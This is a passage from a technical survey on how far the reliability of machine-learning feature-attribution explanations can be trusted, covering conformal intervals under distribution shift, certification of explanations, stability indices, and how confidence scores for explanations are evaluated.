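The denominator includes the new input's weight because that input's error is unknown and could be larger than any calibration error. When all weights are equal, the formula gives the 90th smallest of 99 errors, as before.

Now suppose that 9 of the 99 calibration examples have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1. The total weight is 90 + 9 = 99. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 9,801/900.9, or about 11. The 99 examples carry about as much information on the new data as 11 examples would.

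- **A new input of weight 10** has 10/109 of the total weight, or 9.2%. The calibration errors hold the remaining 90.8%, which is just enough, so the interval is finite. But it must include all nine heavy examples, so the half-width is at least the largest of their errors.
- **A new input of weight 12** has 12/111 of the total weight, or 10.8%. Even including every calibration error reaches only 89.2%, so the interval is infinite.

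The cutoff is a weight of 11. For an attribution that must lie between −1 and 1, an infinite interval covers the whole range. Such an interval is useful because it shows that the calibration set contains too little evidence about these inputs, which is a natural reason to defer the explanation.

The correction requires a known or well-estimated density ratio. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. With equal numbers of both, an input that the classifier assigns probability c of being new has a ratio of c/(1 − c). A probability of 0.90 gives a weight of 9 and 0.99 gives 99, so small errors in the classifier cause large errors in the weights. If the ratio is really 12 and the estimate is 10, the user gets a finite interval where there should be an infinite one. Images from a new scanner may differ so much from the calibration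 images that weighting cannot make up for the missing examples. Even with perfect weights, coverage is guaranteed only on average over the new data, not for each input.

The rule that links an input to its error must also stay the same. The Shapley values in Chandy and colleagues' intervals depend on the true labels, so the lemma requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same too, and concept shift breaks the guarantee. Concept shift does not affect Alkhatib and Lowry's thresholds, because they need no labels.

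Like the scores from selective explanations, those thresholds are also easy to refit, using a few hundred images from the new hospital as the calibration set. That restores exchangeability without a density ratio, as long as later images come from the same source. It would not fix the gap in the proof, so one would still need to count how often the kept regions preserve the prediction.

### Intervals that are wider than necessary

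A mismatched calibration set can also make intervals too wide. If most calibration examples are harder than the new input, their large errors set the half-width. Coverage for these easier inputs is then above the target, but a user who defers whenever an interval is wide would discard good results.

*ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect for prediction intervals with a technique called calibration localization. The technique divides each calibration error by an estimate of the model's instability at that input, then groups the calibration examples into clusters with similar features, predictions and instability. For a new input, it reduces the weight of the most distant cluster almost to zero and recomputes the interval, then does the same for the next most distant. It keeps each change only if the interval does not get wider. The total narrowing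 is the part of the width that came from irrelevant calibration examples.

In an example with used-car prices, the car was seven years old and listed at about $40,300, while many of the 73,245 listings in the calibration set were for old, cheap cars. With four clusters, localization narrowed the interval from $4,855 to $4,545, or 6.4%. The cars that widened the interval the most were 19.5 years old on average. The narrowing depends heavily on the number of clusters. It was 2.7% with two clusters, 23.2% with six and 18.8% with eight.

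Localization is a diagnostic, and it loses the coverage guarantee. It always selects the narrower interval, and it can never return an infinite one because its formula omits the weight of the new input. Yapicioglu and colleagues compared the intervals before and after localization on four datasets with a 90% coverage target.

| Dataset | Width before | Width after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
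|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 7.8 | 7.0 | 89% | 87% |
| Abalone age | 6.7 | 5.7 | 91% | 85% |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 5.6 | 4.9 | 89% | 87% |
| Power plant output | 10.0 | 9.3 | 89% | 87% |

The intervals became 7–15% narrower, which does not match the reducible share of at most 1% that the study reports. Coverage fell on every dataset, so some of the narrowing removed width that the intervals needed.

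Yapicioglu and colleagues also report that the narrowing was usually strongly correlated with the model's instability, with correlations often above 0.9. Much of this comes from the formula, which sets each interval's width to the instability multiplied by a factor from the calibration set. Dividing the narrowing by the original width cancels the instability, and the correlations then ranged from −0.60 to 0.90. So the experiments do not show that a mismatched calibration set narrows the intervals of unstable predictions by a larger fraction.

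## Certificates for the neighbourhood of an input

Conformal intervals lose their guarantee when new inputs differ from the calibration data. Certificates avoid this problem because each one is a statement about how the network behaves close to one particular input, with a proof or a bound on the chance that the statement is false. Anyone who can query the network can compute a certificate for an X-ray from any hospital, and it is as valid for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one.

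### How far an explanation holds

A linear explanation describes the network around one input, and a user may want to know how far away it still applies. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around an input x₀ in which the explanation e keeps a chosen fidelity θ:

maximize w, subject to 1 − |g(x) − e(x)| ≥ θ for every x within w of x₀ in each feature

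Here g is the network's output and w is the half-width of the cube, called a trust region. With θ = 0.75, the explanation may be wrong about the output by at most 0.25 anywhere in the cube.

No program can query every point in a cube, so their method, Ecertify, uses samples:

1. Choose a half-width and query the network at up to Q random points in the cube.
2. If the fidelity is at least θ at every point, accept the cube and try a larger one, querying only the part outside the accepted cube.
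3. If any point fails, try a cube halfway between the last accepted one and the failed one.
4. After a fixed number of cubes (ten in the experiments), report the largest accepted one.

An adaptive version spends more of its queries near the points with the lowest fidelity so far.

The guarantee limits the probability of accepting a cube whose lowest fidelity is at least ε below θ. With Q uniformly sampled queries, this probability is at most exp(−Q·F), where F is the share of the sampled region in which fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. With 1,000 queries, the bound is 0.00005 if F is 1%, but 0.90 if F is 0.01%, which is almost no protection.

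F is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities of the sampled points. If no sample fell in a small region of low fidelity, the estimate will miss that region too.

Such pockets are common when there are many features. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 features, and the explanation gives each a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. The explanation's error is then a quarter of the sum, so around the origin its fidelity stays above 0.75 only while the sum is between −1 and 1. The sum is largest at the corner of the cube where every feature is at its maximum, so the true half-width is 0.001. At random points the features mostly cancel. In a cube of half-width 0.01, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.18, and fewer than one random point in ten million has a sum outside the range from −1 to 1. A search with 10,000 uniform queries would almost certainly accept this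 cube, although it is ten times too wide.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested a function that appears to be of this kind and reported half-widths close to 0.001 for 1,000 features. It is unclear how uniform sampling found the corners in that case. With 10 features, one of their sampling strategies gave an average half-width of 0.117 after 10,000 queries, compared with a true value of 0.1.

Sampling is unnecessary given a known limit l on how fast the network's output can change per unit of distance. For a linear explanation with weights α that is exact at the input, the fidelity is guaranteed to stay above 0.75 within a distance of 0.25/(‖α‖ + l). If ‖α‖ is 2 and l is 3, that distance is 0.05. However, l is often infeasible to compute for a large network, and a loose limit guarantees fidelity only in a tiny region.

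On real images and tables, LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP usually matches the network exactly at the input, while LIME may fit less well there but keep its fidelity above the threshold further out. On one input from a credit dataset, LIME's fidelity at the input was already below 0.75, so it had no trust region, but SHAP did. A wide region is useful for reusing an explanation on nearby inputs, but it does not show that the explanation is the best one for the original input.

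The researchers also checked whether the regions mark where explanations change. In the credit data, LIME explanations of inputs inside a region shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for random inputs outside it. The difference is modest and could be due to the random inputs presumably being further away.

The width of the trust region also depends on how flat the network is. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that certifying a network's robustness is the special case in which the explanation is a constant. If a network's output stays between 0.95 and 1 throughout a cube, an explanation that predicts 1 everywhere has a fidelity of at least 0.95 there, although it contains no information about the features. A user could compute the trust region of a constant explanation as a baseline and check how much wider the real explanation's region is.

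A cube can also contain combinations of features that never occur. If two features are always equal in real data, most inputs in the cube are impossible, and the network's behaviour on them can shrink the region. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching in the compressed space of an autoencoder instead, but that would bring back a dependence on training data.

### Revealing more features

Many users reduce an attribution to a set of important features, such as the highlighted patches of an image. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vision transformer recognizes a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME selected. Revealing three more patches of the photograph changes the prediction to "coral reef".

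Their stability rate measures how often this happens. Let α be the selected set and r the largest number of features to add. The stability rate τᵣ is the share of all such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, a program draws N additions at random, reveals those features, and counts how often the network gives the same answer. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if:

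N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, N is ln(20)/0.02, or about 150 samples. N does not depend on the network, the number of features or the source of the image. For an error of 0.01 at the same confidence, it rises to about 15,000.

A related result needs fewer samples. If N is at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) and every sampled addition preserves the prediction, then with confidence 1 − δ at most a fraction ε of all additions would change it. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that takes 22 samples. Jin and colleagues present this as a certificate of "hard" stability, meaning that no addition changes the prediction, but at these settings up to 10% of additions could change it.

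The rate at radius r mostly reflects additions of exactly r features, because these far outnumber smaller additions. With 100 hidden patches and r = 3, about 97% of the possible additions contain three patches. A rate of 0.95 at radius 3 therefore does not show whether adding a single patch can change the answer. Determining that requires a separate test at radius 1.

Earlier certificates of hard stability only worked for a smoothed network, which averages its predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. Heavy smoothing reduces accuracy, and the guarantees were often much weaker than the network's actual stability. The sampling method works on the original network. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing can raise a theoretical lower bound on the stability rate. For example, if each feature stays visible with probability λ = 0.75, a bound of 0.80 rises to 0.85, but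 the explanation then describes the smoothed network.

An explanation can have a high stability rate and still be wrong, because the rate compares predictions on two partly hidden images and never uses the prediction on the whole image. Suppose a network predicts "healthy" for any brain scan that is mostly blacked out, and "tumour" for the whole scan. If an explanation selects one irrelevant patch, the network predicts "healthy" from that patch alone and after nearly every small addition to it. The stability rate is then close to 1, although the patch does not support the prediction of "tumour". Checking whether the selected features alone reproduce the original prediction would catch this error, and requires only one extra query.

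### Proving which features matter

A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs, can give certainty where sampling cannot. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, which looks for a set of features such that, as long as they keep their values, changing all the others by up to ε each cannot alter the prediction. The set is minimal, so removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee.

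Take a network that answers "yes" when 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ − b is positive, and let every feature change by up to 0.5. Changing x₃ lowers the score by at most 0.25, x₂ by 0.5 and x₁ by 1.5. VeriX+ starts with the least sensitive feature and frees as many as it can:

| Score at the input | Features free to change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | x₂ and x₃ (total effect 0.75) | x₁ |
| 0.6 | x₃ (effect 0.25) | x₁ and x₂ |
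| 0.2 | none | x₁, x₂ and x₃ |

The explanation grows as the prediction gets easier to overturn, so its size can serve as a confidence score. Wu and colleagues found that size helped detect both wrong predictions and out-of-distribution images, and that it detected out-of-distribution images better than softmax confidence, the probability the network gives its top class.

That is evidence about the input and the prediction. The explanation is correct by construction, whatever its size. The score could also fail on some unfamiliar inputs. In the example, an input with a score of 3 has an empty explanation because no allowed change can alter the answer, and an input far from the training data can easily have such a score.

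In the worst case, the time a verifier needs also grows exponentially with the size of the network, so in practice it stops after a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) shows that these timeouts can make explanations larger. When the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the usual procedure adds that feature to the explanation, whether or not it matters. In the paper's example with nine features, the explanation had three, two of them only because of timeouts. For a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the explanation of one handwritten digit covered a large part of the image.

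Their method separates features that can change freely, features for which the verifier found a change that alters the answer, and features the verifier could not resolve. If verification takes longer on unfamiliar images, timeouts alone would make the explanations for those images larger, and a score based on explanation size would depend on the time limit and the computer.

### Complex decision boundaries

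The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network switches from one class to another. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) considers two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels who get the same diagnosis. If the nearby boundary is jagged, the gradient may point to cholesterol for one patient and to sodium for the other. The paper's method, GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation unCertainty), gives explanations near a jagged boundary higher uncertainty.

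GPEC treats the attribution of a feature as an unknown function of the input. It computes explanations for a sample of training inputs and uses a Gaussian process, which estimates a function at a new point from its values at known points, to predict how uncertain the explanation is elsewhere. With a single known input, whose similarity to the new input is s, the variance is:

V = 1 − s²/(1 + σ²)

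Here each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, and σ² is the explainer's sampling noise, which BayesSHAP, for example, can estimate. If σ² is 0.05, the variance is 0.23 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.91 at a similarity of 0.3.

GPEC introduces a new measure of similarity between inputs. It samples points on the decision boundary and measures the distance between them along the boundary. Two inputs are similar if the parts of the boundary near them are a short distance apart by this measure. A winding boundary increases the distance, so the similarity falls and the variance rises.

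Hill and colleagues tested this by simplifying the model and checking whether GPEC's average uncertainty fell. It fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on the German Credit data and from 1.57 to 1.16 on census data, while BayesSHAP's intervals hardly changed. On small colour photographs, GPEC's uncertainty stayed at about 0.03. The test shows that GPEC's uncertainty usually responds to a model's complexity, but they did not check whether uncertain explanations were less faithful.

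GPEC's formula does not guarantee that uncertainty is also higher far from the training data, although Hill and colleagues expected this and their maps of models with two features look that way. GPEC gives each boundary point m a weight proportional to exp(−ρ‖x − m‖²) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the boundary is a straight line, one training input is 1 unit from it, and a new input is on the same perpendicular, 100 units from the boundary. The extra distance multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The two inputs therefore have identical weights, so GPEC treats them as the same input and gives them the same variance. A standard Gaussian process, which Hill and colleagues used as a baseline, would give the distant input a high variance.

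Uncertainty can still increase when an input moves along the boundary, away from the known inputs. Hill and colleagues did not test GPEC on a shifted dataset, and in their synthetic example the training and test inputs filled the same square. In their study of diabetes predictions, explanations for patients with two overnight hospital stays had higher uncertainty, and they suspect that the model had overfitted because there were few such patients. If they are right, GPEC detected the scarce data only indirectly, because overfitting made the boundary complicated.

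### An index of stability

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) rates explainers by how much their explanations change when they supposedly should not. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, start from four axioms:

- Small changes to the input should cause only small changes in the explanation.
- If two features carry the same information, merging them should not change the explanation.
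- Small updates to the model should have little effect on the explanation.
- A mild distribution shift should have little effect on the average explanation.

Each component of the index measures drift, the average change Δ in the explanation, and converts it to a score of 1/(1 + Δ), so the score is 1 when there is no drift and 0.5 when the drift is 1.

Drift is the distance between the average explanations before and after a distribution shift. If the explanation never changes by more than L times the change in the input, the drift is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions.

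Averages can hide large changes in individual attributions. If every patient at one hospital has an attribution of 0.3 for some feature, and at another hospital half have 0.9 and half have −0.3, the average is 0.3 at both and the score is a perfect 1. The component can also penalize correct explanations. For a network that simply outputs x, the exact attribution with a baseline of 0 is x itself. If the average x rises from 1 to 3, the drift is 2 and the score is 1/3, although every attribution is correct. Because the component compares populations, it cannot rate an individual explanation.

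The main experiments covered noise, redundant features, model updates and changes over time, but not this component. Sengupta and colleagues report widespread failures, especially with redundant features. On brain recordings, the drift for SHAP, integrated gradients and the similar method DeepLIFT was between 0.91 and 0.97, which corresponds to scores of about 0.5. But elsewhere in the study, integrated gradients scored 0.96 for redundancy on synthetic data and 0.81 on photographs. One drift in the main results is also negative, which is impossible for a distance. The size of the failures is therefore uncertain.

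The results for changes over time are also puzzling. The table shows the drift between consecutive time steps, where lower means more stable.

| Explainer | Brain recordings | Smartphone movement data | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| SHAP | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.875 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.948 |
| Random attributions | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

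Random attributions should change completely at every step, yet they are rated the most stable of the four on all three datasets. Either the calculation or the random baseline probably differs from its description.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets the highest possible score. In one test, features weighted by a constant explanation explained none of the variation in the outcome, while the gradient multiplied by the input explained 87% but scored only 0.21 for stability over time. They conclude that reliability in their sense is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. However, one of their theorems is evidence against its being necessary. If a network's output jumps at some input, no explainer that follows the output can be stable there, yet its explanation may still be useful.

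### Valid certificates for behaviour the data did not determine

The five networks trained between −1 and 1 in the earlier example had slopes of 3, 0.5, −1, 2 and 1 at x = 2. If each network is exactly linear between 1.5 and 2.5, its slope explains it perfectly there, so all five explanations have a trust region of half-width at least 0.5, with a fidelity of 1. All five certificates are true, although the explanations disagree even on whether the output rises or falls with x. A user with only one of the networks would see a wide trust region and no indication that the training data did not determine the slope.

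A certificate's trust region can widen with distance from the training data. If a ReLU network has its last kink at x = 1.5, the trust region has a half-width of 0.5 at x = 2 and 8.5 at x = 10. A user who treated wide regions as a sign of reliability would trust the explanation more at x = 10, where the network has even less support from data. Judging reliability therefore also requires a measure of that support, such as the distance to the nearest training examples.

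Using a certificate to decide which explanations to defer also reintroduces an assumption about the data. Suppose a hospital withholds explanations with a stability rate below 0.8 because these were usually poor on its own X-rays. On X-rays from elsewhere, 150 samples are still enough to estimate each rate to within 0.1 at 90% confidence, but a low rate may no longer indicate a poor explanation.

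## How the scores are tested

Suppose a hospital withholds every explanation that scores below a threshold. To find out whether this helps, it needs to label each explanation as good or bad and measure how well the score predicts those labels. Nobody knows the true explanation of most predictions, so researchers use proxies to assign the labels. Each proxy has flaws, and a score can look good just because it shares those flaws.

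### Stability under noise

The quickest substitute for checking whether an explanation is correct is to add noise to the input, explain the prediction again, and count the explanation as good if it hardly changes. The main study of uncertainty gating used this test. An explanation that is the same for every input always passes, and a blank one can pass too.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) audited explanations of classifiers that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. On its stability scale, where 1 means no change, SHAP explanations of an XGBoost model scored highest, at 0.978. For some inputs, however, SHAP had given every feature an attribution of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a tiny constant to each value. This turned each all-zero explanation into equal shares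 for all 83 features, so any two of them match perfectly.

Random noise may also be a poor imitation of the relevant shift. Ralinirina and colleagues point out that a drought is not a random disturbance of rainfall.

### Removing or keeping the top features

Deletion and insertion check whether the features that an explanation ranks highest matter to the network. Two versions are common for text, where p is the probability of the predicted class:

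- Comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the top features). Higher is better.
- Sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(top features alone). Lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues found that three measures disagree: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. In their example, a network outputs 20 when all four features are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present, 7 with only features 2 and 3, and 6 with only features 3 and 4.

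| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features have almost no effect on their own. The result of testing a confidence score therefore depends on how the explanations are judged. A score that ranks B first, C second and A third orders all three pairs correctly if explanations are judged by sufficiency, two pairs if by comprehensiveness, and one if by infidelity.

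The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. Sarpong and Commey describe a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly with one another, and the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure is correct, because an attribution does not come with a definition of what it is meant to show about the network. The measure has to be chosen according to how the explanation will be used. When a US lender rejects an applicant, for example, it must state the principal reasons. One method suggested in the official interpretation of the rules is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. That is a reason to replace features with a borderline applicant's values instead of blanks when testing the explanation.

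#### Very confident models

Ralinirina and colleagues also measured fidelity, by replacing the top k features with their average values:

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced)| / |f(x)|

For the XGBoost model, F was about 0.620 whether 3 or 82 of the 83 features were replaced, and whichever explainer chose them. The audit attributes this to overconfidence, meaning that the model's outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that F can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. F could also be flat because the model relies on a few features and both explainers found them. Replacing three random features would show which cause is right, but the audit doesn't report that comparison.

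The audit also interprets F backwards, because F is 1 when replacing the top features changes nothing. For the neural network, F was 0.984 for LIME's top three features, so replacing them changed the output by less than 2%, yet the audit concludes that they are important. Replacing SHAP's top three changed the output by 16%. The audit's Trust Score is the average of stability and F, which gives LIME 0.812 and SHAP 0.729. With 1 − F in place of F, SHAP would lead by 0.47 to 0.43.

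Deletion tests that measure changes in probability can still understate a feature's importance when the model is confident. If removing a feature lowers a probability from 0.9999 to 0.999, the drop is only 0.0009, so the feature looks unimportant even though the odds have fallen tenfold. Biswas had the same problem with accurate deepfake detectors and switched to rank correlations.

#### The replacement value

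Deletion also needs a baseline, meaning the values that replace the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with baselines such as black, noise, averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion changed greatly with the baseline, so someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

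Even for a linear function, the best ranking of features can depend on the baseline. Suppose f = 4x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.5, 3). Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 3, so the best ranking puts x₂ first. If the baseline instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, adding it to x₁ changes the output by 2 on average and adding it to x₂ changes it by 0.5, so x₁ should come first. Gradient multiplied by input is among the best methods for the first baseline, and the plain gradient is among the best for the second.

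Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but only because it mostly favors whichever method restores an image the network can recognize fastest. It starts from an image made entirely of the baseline, and about 80% of the score came from images far from the training data in the network's feature space. The insertion scores for wildlife and bird photographs in an earlier section probably have the same bias.

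Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image close to the training data. Filling the deleted region with a generative model doesn't solve this. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow, and the deletion test will wrongly show that the snow is unimportant. For each network, they instead compute a baseline image that produces zero activation in the second-to-last layer, which gave a better trade-off than the usual baselines.

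#### Inputs the network never learned

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that a deletion test measures something real about a single trained network, since the network's output does change when words are removed. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, and that on the unnatural inputs that deletion creates, the explanation partly reflects other things.

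They give the example of a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If the test replaces the word with a mask symbol, every result depends on the network's output for that symbol. The symbol never appeared in training, so the network's design, settings and random starting weights largely determine the output. A deletion score depends on this output too.

Their remedy is to include a masked copy of each text in its training batch, with most of the words hidden and the original label kept. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets but raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. It also changed which explainers looked best. The table shows sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in percentage points averaged over keeping 5% to 50% of the words.

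| Explainer | Ordinary training | Training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Anchors (seeks words that fix the prediction) | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors beat LIME on the ordinary networks and lost to it on the others. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency, beat both. Its negative sufficiency on the ordinary networks means that they were more confident with at least half of the words removed than with the whole text. An explainer can therefore do well on this measure by finding odd inputs that happen to make the network highly confident, and a confidence score that predicts sufficiency may only be predicting whether the explainer found such an input.

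The remedy requires retraining, so the test is run on a different network from the original. Someone auditing a finished network can't use the remedy, though they can recalibrate the network's outputs on masked inputs, as ReCalX does. Hase and colleagues don't claim that the remedy completely removes the influence of the random seed.

### Known causes, agreeing models and experts

Researchers plant the cause of each label in synthetic data, but as with the benzene rings in the tests of ConfExplainer, the network may have learned to rely on something else. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns of this and adds that a weak network may reach its answers in an entirely different way. On some standard datasets, even picking random nodes or edges recovers the planted answer, so a good match proves little.

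*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined a well-known dataset in which the planted cause is a group of nodes shaped like a house, a square with a triangle on top. The house led the network to the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone. The test would penalize an explainer that returns only the triangle for the missing edges, even though the triangle may be exactly what the network needs to make its prediction. The paper recommends searching for the smallest shape that produces the prediction and using that as the standard.

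Agreement among models is also a poor test of explanations, because correct explanations of different models can disagree, as they did on the COMPAS data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead collects models that predict about equally well and tests the explainer's faithfulness on each one separately. On house prices, the rank correlation between SHAP's attributions and the measured effects was between 0.58 and 0.66 for every model, and 6% of cases failed the faithfulness check. On wine quality, where the chemical features are correlated, 20–26% failed. Testing each model shows whether the explainer's quality depends on which of these models someone happened to train.

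Experts can mark the part of an X-ray that should matter, but comparing an explanation with their marks only tests whether it is plausible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that judging explanations by eye can favour attractive pictures that change little when the network changes.

Expert labels can also contradict automatic measures. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested an automatic measure of whether a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, is faithful. The measure removes steps and checks whether the answer changes. Its agreement with human judgments was 0.349, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It gave its lowest ratings to reasoning that was both faithful and correct, probably because a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing steps. The human labels may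 also be wrong, since annotators read the text and cannot observe the computation. Where the labels and the measure disagree, a confidence score cannot predict both.

One kind of test doesn't require judging whether an explanation is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) randomize a network's weights or its training data and check whether the explanation's uncertainty changes. If it doesn't, the uncertainty can't reflect what the network learned. Ensembles passed both tests with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LIME. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a score can change when the weights are randomized and still fail to identify a trained network's bad explanations.

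### Measuring how well a score predicts the verdict

Suppose a method gives ten explanations a score of 0.9 and another ten a score of 0.6. On familiar data, 9 of the first ten and 6 of the second ten are right, which matches the scores. After a distribution shift, only 6 of ten explanations scored 0.9 and 3 of ten scored 0.6 are right, so the scores are too high.

| Measure | Familiar data | After the shift |
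|---|---|---|
| Share right, none deferred | 75% | 45% |
| Share right, lower-scoring half deferred | 90% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| The same area for a random order | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.3 |

The second row gives precision when 50% of explanations are deferred. This is the most direct measure of how useful the scores are in practice, but only at that deferral rate. Deferring the half with the lowest scores raises the share of correct explanations among the rest by 15 points, both before and after the shift.

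AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds at once. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it, it is the probability that a random right case has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right scores higher) + ½·P(tie)

On the familiar data, the 15 right and 5 wrong explanations make 75 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right explanation has the higher score in 9 × 4 = 36 pairs, and the scores are tied in 9 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 33. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (36 + 16.5)/75 = 0.70. After the shift, the same calculation gives 64.5/99, or 0.65.

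A risk-coverage curve plots the share of wrong explanations among those kept (the risk) against the share kept (here called coverage, a different use of the word from the coverage of an interval). If R_k is the risk among the k highest-scoring explanations, the area under the curve is the average:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

A lower area is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of deferral in image classification, replaces R_k within a group of tied scores with its expected value under a random order, so that the order of the file can't affect the result. In the example, the area triples after the shift, but the area for a random order also rises, and the gap between the two stays at 0.10. The explanations are worse, but the score is as useful as before. A reader who sees only the area can't tell whether the explanations or the score got worse.

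Calibration error, applied to explanation scores, weights each group's gap by its share n_b/n of the explanations:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n)·|share right in group b − average score in group b|

After the shift, the calibration error is ½·|0.6 − 0.9| + ½·|0.3 − 0.6| = 0.3. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) also reports the largest gap between score and accuracy in any group, which the average can hide. If 90 explanations score 0.9 and 81 of them are right, while another 10 score 0.6 and none are right, the calibration error is 0.06, but the largest gap is 0.6. The result also depends on how the groups are formed and, as Biswas found, on how the calculation treats ties.

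In the example, the scores keep their order but lose their calibration, which also happens in practice. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict whether a security filter for language models had made the right decision, and tested them on 13 datasets absent from training. The AUROC stayed high, but even the best-calibrated combination had a calibration error of 0.206. Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from every score restores calibration, although finding that number requires verdicts on the new data. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) notes that no such rescaling can repair a loss of ranking.

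When the verdict is a number, such as an infidelity value, rank correlation compares the two orders directly:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an explanation's two ranks. If five explanations rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by faithfulness, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. As the gating study showed, the correlation should be calculated across individual explanations, not across averages for whole noise levels. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that more confident explanations from an older language model tended to be more faithful. For chain-of-thought explanations, this was true on four of five datasets.

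The basic measure for intervals is coverage, the share of them that contain the true value. If 184 of 200 intervals contain it, coverage is 92%. With a 90% target, chance alone would move that figure by about 2 points. Average coverage can hide a failure on some kinds of input, so *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) also reports coverage for the worst-covered disease.

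### A sound test under shift

#### Fix everything in advance

Testers should fix the score, its threshold and any fitted weights on familiar data before looking at the shifted data. In the example, someone who accepts a 10% error rate would keep the explanations that score 0.9. After the shift, 40% of the explanations kept at that threshold are wrong. Choosing the threshold on the shifted data would hide this increase, and a hospital could not do so in practice.

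Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, show how much the result can depend on this. They tested a score for predictions, but stability-based explanation scores use the same idea. To compute their consistency score, they apply six mild changes to an image, such as a 2° rotation or a slight blur, and record how often the predicted label stays the same and how much the confidence changes.

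On noisy images, adding the consistency measurements to the network's confidence raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.13 when the combination was fitted on labelled images with the same noise. The gain was 0.009 when it was fitted on clean images, and 0.002 when it was fitted on all the other families of corruptions.

#### Use natural shifts, and more than one

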